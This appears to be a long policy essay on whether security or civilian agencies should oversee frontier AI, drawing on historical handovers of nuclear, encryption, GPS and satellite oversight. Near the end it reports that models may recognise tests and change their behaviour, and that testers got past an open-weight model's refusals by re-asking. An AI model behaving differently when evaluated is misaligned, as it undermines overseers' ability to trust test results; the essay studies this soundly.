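| Atomic energy | 3 October 1945: Truman asks Congress for a law | 31 December 1946 | 1.2 | The date in Truman's transfer order |
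| Encryption exports | January 1992: State proposes moving mass-market software | 15 November 1996 for jurisdiction; 14 January 2000 for freer exports | 4.8; 8 | A presidential order; then a popular House bill and a pending court case |
| Satellites | 1992: some satellites move to Commerce | November 1996, undone in March 1999; again in November 2014 | About 4; about 22 to the lasting move | Clinton's decision; later, the effective date of new rules |
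| Space traffic | June 2018: presidential directive | Unfinished | More than 8 so far | None; the January 2026 release date passed |

The start dates are debatable. If we count from the National Science Foundation's first planning meeting in March 1990, the internet's move took five years instead of twelve. Atomic energy is the fastest completed case on any reasonable definition. One reason may be that the Army's wartime organisation was already breaking up, so the existing arrangement could hardly have continued.

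Announced target dates had little effect. The regional networks missed theirs, the Pentagon beat the 2006 deadline for GPS by six years, and the government gave up its role in internet names sixteen years later than it had expected. The dates that held were those that a law or order fixed as the day of the change, as with the atomic handover and the return of satellites to the State Department in 1999. Officials had taken about four years to move satellites out of the State Department, but Congress brought them back only ten months after the first House vote.

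### Testing the conditions

Commercial maturity was neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight to move. The Atomic Energy Commission took control of the nuclear program a decade before the country had a full-scale nuclear power station. Encryption stayed on the Munitions List for another eleven years after 1985, when about 20 companies were already selling DES products. Maturity does determine whether the government can stop paying, which is why the internet backbone could go to private carriers while the GPS satellites could not.

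Commercial maturity can even count against a civilian agency. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the second Trump administration justified ending TraCSS, Commerce's collision-warning system, by arguing that companies had shown they could do the work and the 2018 directive had therefore met its purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee replied that the job was "inherently governmental". Both positions are consistent with companies tracking satellites well, so commercial maturity could not settle who should issue the warnings.

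Oversight of atomic energy also moved when the technology was not available elsewhere, since no other country had the bomb. Encryption shows that availability is not sufficient. In January 1992 the State Department argued that mass-market software was too widespread to control, but exporters waited eight more years for most of the freedom this implied. Civilian services corrected the deliberate error in GPS signals for at least five years before the Pentagon removed it. Availability makes it easier for an agency to give up control but does not force it to, because the agency can always argue that a leaky restriction still slows some adversaries.

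The role of a substitute control is clearest for GPS, where the restriction ended about ten weeks after the Joint Staff reported that regional jamming was ready. The internet backbone did not need a substitute, because the government had no security restriction to replace. Oversight of atomic energy moved with all the old restrictions in place. A substitute is also not sufficient, since the Clipper chip was designed as one and few customers would buy it.

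The record is more regular for moves that loosened a control a security agency valued, which usually came with another safeguard. GPS had regional jamming, encryption had technical reviews and sales reports, and the 2014 satellite move had a ban on exports to China. The partial satellite move of 1992 lacked such a safeguard, because the Defense Department did not monitor launches that Commerce had licensed, and the conduct that followed helped to reverse the fuller move of 1996. Four cases are few, and the rule was derived from them, but a substitute safeguard is the best supported of the technical conditions.

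Verification capacity influenced timing less than its prominence in writing about AI suggests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found verification a dominant theme in their proposals for international institutions and agreements. Most of those proposals concern rival states, which cannot take on each other's experts, whereas a new overseer within the same government can take on its predecessor's staff, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

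Verification in the strict sense did not determine when any of the six moves happened. Before the GPS decision, the Pentagon tested its own jamming, not what users did with the signal. Weak verification did affect how well a move worked afterwards, as with the unmonitored satellite launches and NIST's dependence on the NSA's advice.

A civilian agency with money and staff comes closest to being a necessary condition, but only for functions that need daily work. It takes no budget to stop adding errors to a satellite's clock, but warning thousands of satellite operators about collisions requires one. FedScoop reports that the administration's 2027 request for the Office of Space Commerce was about 80 per cent below the $52.5 million enacted for 2026. An official told a House subcommittee that the question was how the federal government should provide tracking data, not whether it should. The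 military and civilian warning services now run side by side. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* says the military intends to stop its routine warnings eventually, but gives no date. In effect, the military cannot stop until the civilian service is dependable, and that depends on funding the White House keeps proposing to cut.

Resources are also not enough for an agency to keep oversight. The Atomic Energy Commission had the plants, laboratories and people, but it still lost custody of the bombs.

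The same episode is the best evidence on separable military needs. Separability was neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight to move. The commission took over a programme whose main product was weapons, and the handover to Commerce is still unfinished even though the armed forces would keep their own catalogue of space objects. But separability does much to explain which functions stayed where Congress or the president put them. The services said they could not fight with weapons they had never handled, and they got the bombs back between 1951 and 1967, while the plants and laboratories remained civilian. The NSA could not separate its need to read foreign messages from the sale of strong codes abroad, and it kept a role in reviewing exports. The Defense Department had put its traffic on a separate network and never tried to recover the backbone. Hatz describes a related argument from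 the history of missile treaties, that inspectors can enforce a limit only if they can tell civilian systems from military ones.

A fall in perceived threat fits the atomic handover and the moves of the late 1990s. It was not necessary in 1983, when the Defense Department split the ARPANET the same year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, or in 2014, when most commercial satellites left the Munitions List although Congress still distrusted China enough to ban satellite exports there. It was not sufficient in March 1990, when the Pentagon began to enforce the GPS restriction four months after the Berlin Wall opened, or in 1993, when Clinton backed the Clipper chip although the Soviet Union no longer existed.

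Rising alarm has better predicted moves toward security control. The Korean War led to the transfer of nuclear bombs to the Air Force, and fear of Chinese missiles returned satellite export controls to the State Department. Biotechnology began in civilian laboratories and followed a similar course. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) describes how concern about bioterrorism after the 2001 anthrax attacks led Congress to restrict foreign researchers and extend export rules to laboratory work.

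### The limits of six cases

The seven conditions could combine in 128 ways even if each could only be present or absent, and the table has only seven rows. Many different sets of conditions would therefore fit the record equally well, and a single case can change the conclusion. If the atomic energy case were removed, commercial maturity, availability elsewhere and a substitute control would all be at least partly present in every row. The finding that none of these three was necessary depends on one transfer, made almost half a century before the next.

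The cases are also a selected group. They are on the list partly because someone moved oversight or ordered a move, and technologies that the armed forces simply kept are missing. The history offers a partial remedy, because officials sometimes refused a change and later accepted it, with much the same technology and agencies involved:

- In 1948 Truman refused to give the bombs to the armed forces, and in 1951 he released nine. The Korean War had begun in between.
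- In 1995 the National Research Council wanted the GPS error switched off at once, and the Pentagon kept it. By 2000 the Pentagon had a jamming method that it trusted.
- In October 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher refused to give up the remaining commercial satellites, and in March 1996 Clinton overruled that decision. The technology can hardly have changed much in five months.
- In 1992 the Defense Department blocked the transfer of mass-market encryption, and in 1996 Clinton ordered a broader one. By then the Clipper chip had failed, a researcher had broken an export-strength key, and a committee of experts had recommended looser controls.

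The first two pairs point to a threat and a substitute control. The satellite pair points to a president's choice, which none of the seven conditions explains well. In the encryption pair, too many things changed at once to separate the causes.

Leung's thesis, which looks for a common political pattern in powerful technologies, has a similar problem. Leung scored seven candidate technologies for economic value, importance to security and breadth of use. The three highest scorers, aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, became the case studies. Leung excluded nuclear technology because it scored low on breadth, though it scored high on the other two measures. All three cases are American, and all had to be mature enough for their history to have run its course. Leung also refined the model using the same cases that tested it, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

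Under that model, the government restricts a technology more as firms commercialise it, for example through export controls. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that security agencies give up control as a technology matures commercially. Leung's model fits satellites in 1999 and encryption until the later 1990s, when the government loosened its rules. Leung reads that change as a tacit admission that the government could not stop strong encryption from spreading. Commercial maturity thus seems to raise the stakes for both sides without determining which one prevails.

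Leung also suggests that governments may resist a technology's spread more strongly if it began in defence rather than civilian research, but found too little evidence to test this. The six cases here cannot test it either, because in nearly all of them the armed forces or intelligence agencies had the technology first or paid for it.

It is hardest to tell which conditions mattered when there is only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan, the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, for lessons about technologies such as AI. They warn that it is a single observation and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore give less weight to the outcome than to how officials formed beliefs and reacted to information. They also judge that the plan's failure was overdetermined,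 meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. If so, we cannot tell from the outcome which of them mattered.

The late 1990s present the same problem. Oversight moved in four of the six cases between April 1995 and May 2000. The Cold War was over, online commerce was growing, and Clinton was president throughout. Any of these could account for the cluster. The atomic handover came sixteen months after Japan's formal surrender, so the end of an emergency could be the deeper cause in five of the six cases.

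The delays after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 varied widely, from a little over three years for the backbone to nearly five for encryption and satellites and more than eight for GPS. The end of the Cold War probably made these moves thinkable, and more specific factors then determined how long each one took: paying customers for the backbone, a working jammer for GPS, and lobbying, lawsuits and presidential decisions for the rest. This explanation is plausible, but we cannot prove it from the six cases.

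Other recent work draws narrower lessons from history. Hatz acknowledges that nuclear institutions can't simply be copied for AI, because AI is software with many uses and private firms build it. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts, helps identify approaches that will fail, and makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, matches each precedent to a kind of AI. Nuclear-style governance might suit expensive systems that could do broad harm and depend on physical assets, while the internet's model might suit low-risk systems. Vermeer advises caution about the model used for encryption. On this view, atomic energy and the internet followed different paths because they were different kinds of technology, so there is no reason to expect one rule to cover both.

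It is uncertain whether history improves anyone's judgement. For *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues ran a workshop that used past cases to help participants work backwards from imagined futures to the policies that might lead there. They called it an initial exploration and recommended designing later workshops to measure whether the history had helped.

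### Money, parties and rival agencies

Budgets explain why some moves happen and others stall. The National Science Foundation ended its backbone partly to free money for new projects, while the transfer of space traffic work stalled as the new agency waited for funding. Budgets explain little about GPS, because the government went ahead with its correction system despite the expense.

Party politics alone does not explain the satellite reversal. A Republican House acted against a Democratic president in an election year, and partisan feeling may explain why the scandal got so much attention. But the House voted 364 to 54 for the export ban, and Republicans held fewer than 230 seats, so well over 100 Democrats must have voted for it too. Party politics explains space traffic even less well. Trump ordered the transfer in 2018 and proposed to end the programme in 2025, and a Republican Congress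 put the money back. Zaidi and Dafoe found that atomic policy in the 1940s was mostly muddling through, driven by domestic politics, short-term aims and poor information, and much of the satellite story seems similar.

Committees may matter more than parties in deciding whether oversight moves. The 2001 attempt to return satellite licensing to the Commerce Department had sponsors from both parties. The International Relations Committee, which oversees the State Department, approved the change even though State would have lost control of the licences. The Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department, struck it out. Defense had gained the most from State's control.

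Rivalry between agencies accounts for much of the delay in encryption, and it suggests a pattern that the seven conditions don't cover. Moves tended to last when the agency losing the function had agreed to them. The Pentagon recommended ending the GPS error, and no president has restored it. The Defense and State Departments endorsed the 2014 satellite move, which still stands. The State Department had opposed the 1996 one, and Congress reversed it. Groves was willing to accept a commission but not civilian custody of the weapons, and only custody went back to the armed forces.

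However, a transfer can stall even when the outgoing agency and the customers support it, as the TraCSS transfer did. After the administration proposed to cancel TraCSS, the Space Force command responsible for the work said it would "continue to advocate" for the aims of the 2018 directive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*. The Space Review reports that industry groups representing more than 450 companies asked Congress to save the programme, partly to free the Space Force for security work.

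Encryption fits the pattern awkwardly, because Clinton moved it to Commerce after the Defense Department had refused. It has stayed there, although the NSA kept a role in the reviews. The match could also be luck. An unrelated factor that is as likely to be present as absent would match all six cases one time in 64, and someone who tried twenty independent factors of that sort would have about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one that matched. Agreement may also not be a separate cause, because an agency is more likely to consent once it has a jammer, a network of its own or some other way to meet its needs.

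## Should security or civilian agencies lead on frontier AI?

Past moves between agencies tended to last when the agency losing a function agreed to the move. The agencies disagreed about frontier AI. In May 2026 the National Cyber Director proposed an evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and officials at the Commerce Department, which already had a testing centre, resisted. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Washington Post's sources described a "knife fight". A few weeks later Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA director the power to designate models, but legislators, companies and researchers still dispute whether a security agency should have it. Some would divide the work between the two kinds of agency, and others want no executive agency to decide on releases.

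### The case for a security lead

The argument for putting a security agency in charge has four premises:

1. The most urgent danger from current models is hacking, and the NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency.
2. To judge that danger, testers need secret information about what foreign hackers can do, and only people with security clearances may see it.
3. Published test results could help attackers.
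4. Foreign governments are trying to steal or tamper with the models, and stopping them is a job for security agencies.

If these are true, a security agency should run the tests and decide which models need special handling.

Hardly anyone disputes the NSA's skill. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*). In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

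Himes and Kosiba were both asking for access, however, and the NSA could have access even if a civilian agency ran the testing. Himes added that Commerce should also have a role. The case for NSA leadership needs a further argument, that the best experts should also have the power to decide. There is some recent evidence for that argument. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced it off the market in June, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That could equally be a reason to give CAISI more authority.

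A civilian agency without its own experts may lead only in name, as happened with encryption. Congress put NIST in charge of civilian computer security standards in 1987 but gave it none of the NSA's cryptographers, and NIST went on deferring to the NSA.

The need for secret information is a weaker argument for security agencies to lead, because civilians can hold clearances. OpenAI accepts that the government has classified intelligence that no company can match. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, proposes that security agencies lend CAISI staff and data, and that CAISI get access to classified computers.

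The nearest precedent is the National Research Council's 1996 committee on encryption, which saw classified material and still thought the public could debate the issue without it. But a committee writing about policy needs far less classified detail than a team assessing whether a model could break into a defended military network.

The case for keeping the tests themselves secret is stronger. Unlike a car's crash-test score, a detailed hacking benchmark could help criminals by showing them which abilities to look for in a model and how to measure progress on their own. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges this risk. A column in Semafor grants that secret approval methods would be unacceptable for medicines, but argues that the government would want to keep knowledge of offensive hacking private.

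The need to keep test questions secret does not justify hiding the rules. The government could classify the benchmark and still publish which developers should submit models, what happens after a designation, and how a company can object. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, made a similar complaint about the unpublished framework: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

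The Data Encryption Standard supports both points. Its design criteria made it stronger, but because they were secret, critics suspected a trapdoor for more than a decade.

The threat from foreign spies is real. In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, lists other threats, including poisoned training data and malicious prompts that disrupt the systems models run on (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

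But an agency can guard a laboratory without judging what the laboratory makes, and NSPM-11 had already assigned the NSA to help protect companies. Military control also doesn't reliably keep spies out. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb in 1945 while working at Los Alamos, which the Army ran. We can't tell from this one case whether a civilian agency would have caught him.

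### The case for a civilian lead

Advocates of a civilian lead argue that the agency overseeing AI should not want the models for its own operations, and that outsiders must be able to check the agency's work. They also argue that AI's dangers go well beyond hacking, and that companies, allies and the public will cooperate more readily with an open standards body. On this view, a civilian agency should lead and the NSA should advise it. OpenAI holds a version of this position, as does Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of a bill for civilian-led oversight. She told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

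#### The conflict of interest

The NSA both attacks foreign networks and protects American ones. According to a New York Times report that Defense One relays, it has been using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. It is also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. So the NSA's director, who decides which models are dangerous, also runs an agency that wants to use them.

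This could distort the NSA's judgement. It might favour keeping a model from the public to preserve its own advantage, or go easy on a developer whose model it needs. It might also keep quiet about software flaws that a model found, so that the agency could exploit them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on these incentives.

Supporters of the NSA can reply that people who break into networks learn how to defend them, so separating the two jobs would waste expertise. Kosiba's assurance that a human would "double-, triple-check" the agency's work helps their case less, because it concerned compliance with surveillance law, and an agency can obey that law while setting a self-serving threshold.

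A better safeguard is the order's requirement that the NSA director consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, but it became weaker in November. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will also run the National Cyber Director's office until the Senate confirms a permanent head. For now, one of the outside officials the NSA director must consult is therefore the head of the intelligence community.

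The conflict-of-interest argument has the strongest historical support of the arguments for civilian leadership. The NSA promoted Dual EC, the suspect random number generator, while advising NIST on standards, and it stood to gain from the spread of a bad product. An AI threshold offers a less direct way to benefit, since the NSA would gain from restricting a good product.

Civilian agencies have conflicts of interest too. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which could lead it to go easy on a successful industry. Transformer reports that some members of the House have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department for this reason. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem with nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974. Outsiders might spot such bias if Commerce published its findings, but they could not check a classified test.

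#### Secrecy

Guariglia (2026), testifying for the Electronic Frontier Foundation about security agencies' use of AI, argued that government secrecy keeps the public and lawmakers from learning when models make mistakes. The same objection applies to classified tests of commercial models. If the NSA wrongly judged a model harmless, outsiders could not repeat the test and find the error.

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, goes further in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He fears that the government could secretly test models the public does not know exist and limit who may use them. He thinks a government monopoly on frontier AI could have "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever is president.

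Ball also argues that openness produces better decisions. He compares a society to a computer with many processors, because millions of people can work out how to deal with a new technology at the same time. A small group of officials cannot do that. He estimated that about 15 of the 20 or so people designing the new system knew little about AI, though he called the NSA's cyber experts "quite excellent" and said he did not blame the officials for improvising. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which has an interest in limiting government control, but that does not affect the merits of his argument about decisions.

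Moving the work to a civilian agency would not by itself answer Ball's objection. The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian monopoly, and it kept embarrassing documents secret. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while it continued testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, not the NSA, later declined to release key documents about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Outsiders need the government to have a duty to publish that the White House cannot suspend. A civilian agency is a more natural place for that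 duty, but does not automatically have it.

In his letter, Budd argues for openness on practical grounds. He notes that CAISI helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing its findings of security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asks the White House to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA's and publish as much of it as possible.

#### Dangers beyond hacking

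Uren points out that AI companies also worry about models helping people make biological and chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. OpenAI also warns that people could lose control of AI systems, and that AI could speed up its own development too quickly for governments to respond.

This argument shows that the NSA shouldn't do everything, but not that Commerce should lead. NIST has no special expertise in biological weapons either, and its testing taskforce relied on the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's laboratories. The NSA could borrow experts too. The executive order also gave the NSA only the hacking tests, so the objection mostly concerns a broader security role, which the administration has considered. In May, officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use, according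 to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

History is little help in deciding which agencies should lead, because overseers of nuclear weapons, cryptography and satellites each judged a fairly narrow set of dangers. None had to assess the risks of hacking, disease and loss of control in a single product.

#### Trust

Budd calls NIST's experts a trusted resource for American AI companies. The trust of foreign customers may matter even more. Ball said the biggest worry he heard abroad, especially in Europe, was that Americans would switch off their models when they got angry. He said the June export controls had confirmed that worry.

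But Commerce, a civilian department, imposed those controls. The NSA had reportedly accepted Anthropic's limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons while other parts of the War Department were cancelling the company's contracts. Companies and foreign governments seem to judge an agency by what it does to them, whether it is a security or civilian agency.

The history of encryption standards supports the same conclusion. NIST's open competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard earned trust that the agency's civilian status alone could not, since NIST also standardized Dual EC, a random number generator widely suspected of containing an NSA backdoor.

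### Dividing the work

A third group thinks both kinds of agency are necessary because no single agency has all the expertise and the government can separate the functions, so each agency should do what it is best at. The NSA might run classified hacking tests while a civilian centre tests for other dangers, deals with developers and publishes what it can. Himes and Budd favour a role for both. Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should help assess models but should not control the process.

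Britain already works roughly this way. Its AI Security Institute is a civilian body that cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that it has more influence within government than CAISI has in the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This difference may be due to money and staff as much as institutional design, since the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding.

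Critics can ask who decides when the partners disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order does not settle what happens if agencies disagree with a developer about how serious a flaw is, or fail to finish their tests within 30 days. In June, Commerce's export controls temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. A single lead agency might have avoided that.

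Shared oversight also requires capable agencies. CISA, which is supposed to help develop the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The centre also says that the NSA went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025 and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks.

Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was also missing from the task force, and that experts thought its absence could hamper the group's work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Several agencies officially share the work, but Clayton now leads the intelligence community, the task force and, for now, the White House cyber office.

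The 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA shows how shared authority can go wrong. The two agencies were supposed to settle matters jointly, but NIST generally gave way. The division of satellite exports between Commerce and State has been steadier since 2014. Each department decides its own cases, and the two do not need to agree on every one.

### No executive control over releases

The last position is that neither the NSA nor Commerce should decide whether a company may release a model. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that if a company cannot earn money from a model until officials approve it, officials can demand concessions. They might begin by asking for safeguards against hacking, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel concludes that the government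 should keep testing voluntary.

Loesel's main example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until satisfied that a model reflected "core socialist values", which turned registration into a licensing requirement. The example shows how a light requirement can become stricter, but American companies can challenge officials in independent courts, as Anthropic has done.

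Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the American order already gives officials similar leverage, even though the order is voluntary. It does not define the "trusted partners" who get a model early or specify how long they may have it before anyone else. Officials could use early access to reward allies, and large developers could use their influence to keep out competitors.

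Some smaller developers share the second worry. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the White House's presentation of the framework in August. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some of their makers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Several events in 2026 suggest that the concern is justified:

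- In February the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found this an unconstitutional abuse of power, and the dispute was still in the courts in August.
- When Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, it took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).
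- Transformer describes the June export controls as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

The administration's allies deny that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic influenced the export controls. But if Transformer's account is right, a civilian department's formal authority over those controls made little difference.

Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, took the opposite view in May. He wanted models released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is reasonable in one respect, since few people would let drug companies alone decide whether their products were safe. But the FDA works under a law that sets out what a company must prove, and the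 company can challenge the agency's decision in court. According to Semafor's column, nobody really expects to certify an AI model as safe, because people use it for so many purposes.

The Brennan Center also distrusts this administration's discretion, but it wants the government to be able to slow or stop a release rather than leave releases entirely to companies. It says Congress could fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models.

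OpenAI's proposal lies in between. Testing by CAISI would eventually become compulsory for the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed the testing deadline. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI also says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with leaving each release to the lab that profits from it, particularly if testers have found a serious danger.

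The satellite disputes of the 1990s show that export licensing can raise suspicions of both favouritism and punishment. Critics suspected President Clinton of approving one Loral satellite to reward a donor, and the State Department of returning the application for another to punish the company. Neither suspicion was proved, but the licensing office gave no reasons for its decisions, so it could do little to rebut the suspicions.

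## Are the conditions for civilian oversight present in frontier AI?

Returning the lead on frontier AI to a civilian agency would be a modest formal change. Commerce already runs the unclassified tests and holds the export controls, and the companies operate the models. The NSA director would have to give up the power to designate covered frontier models, and CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, would have to take the lead on the classified hacking tests. The seven conditions from the earlier cases help to judge how close this change is.

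Commercial maturity does not explain why oversight shifted when the NSA gained its power in June 2026, and it does not predict the next shift. Private companies were already building and selling frontier models when the Commerce Department set up its institute in 2023, and they were still doing so in June 2026.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Availability elsewhere is easier to measure for AI than it was for encryption, because several groups compare closed models with open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a general index. The count then rises by one each day until a better open-weight model appears.

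Two groups have measured hacking ability separately. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* did so for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The table also includes two general estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

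| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | Leading models, on average | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| General (Epoch AI) | Leading models, on average | 4 months | May 2026 |
| General (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later | November and December 2026 |
| General (Raschka) | Ergo, from Amazon | 175 days at release | December 2026 |
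| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, from China | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

AISI had measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed by its own tests. Barry's longer figure does not prove that it widened again, because the two groups used different tests. The gap may still have widened, because in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match them. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

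The open-weight models are also released with fewer safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What a restriction on one model is worth

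Commerce's June export controls on Anthropic's models are a good worked example. Fable 5, the public version, was released on 9 June according to Raschka's figures, three days before the controls. Suppose Commerce had kept the controls in place instead of lifting them on 30 June.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 4 November. Fable 5 must have scored lower, because the first closed model to reach 337 was Fable 5.1, on 1 September. So by 4 November, a foreigner barred from Fable 5 could have downloaded a higher-scoring model. Counting from 12 June, the restriction would have kept Fable 5's general ability scarce for at most 145 days.

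Commerce was worried about hacking, where open-weight models lag further behind. If that lag is four to seven months, an open-weight equal of Mythos 5, the more powerful of the two restricted models, would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A restriction would be useful for those four to seven months, minus the time officials spent deciding on it. The Joint Staff took 14 months to plan the end of the GPS restriction. If officials took that long to restrict an AI model, an open-weight equal would already be available.

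Exporters might also use the lag to argue that a model met export law's test of foreign availability. Quantity would not be an obstacle when anyone can copy the file, so the argument would depend on whether the foreign model was comparable in the ability that worried officials. A general index is not enough to determine that.

Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that limits on one closed model no longer matter much. He wrote in June, the week the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

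"Moot" is an overstatement. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. But defenders also have to get repairs to users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

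The condition of availability elsewhere is therefore partly met. Restricting a closed model for a few months can still be useful, but restricting it permanently would be futile. This favours an overseer that can decide quickly, which might be a security or a civilian agency.

### What a test before release can establish

Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has the ability being tested. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model that completes it can clearly carry out an attack of that length, but the simulation has no active defenders, so the same attack might fail against a well-guarded company.

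Failure is weaker evidence. A model may stall because it does not know how to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan, and AISI says it cannot tell from its results which is the cause. Testers also limit each run, in this case to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and an attacker might use more or give the model better tools. AISI thinks its own set-up led it to slightly underestimate what the open-weight models could do.

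Rare behaviour is even harder to find. If a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks, a test of 122 runs would miss it about 89 per cent of the time (0.999¹²² ≈ 0.89). A company with many customers would see it often.

That calculation assumes a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is getting harder to defend. AISI warns that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would make the test's results less reliable.

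A model can mention that it might be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour in its tests of Mythos 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found that this had happened in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

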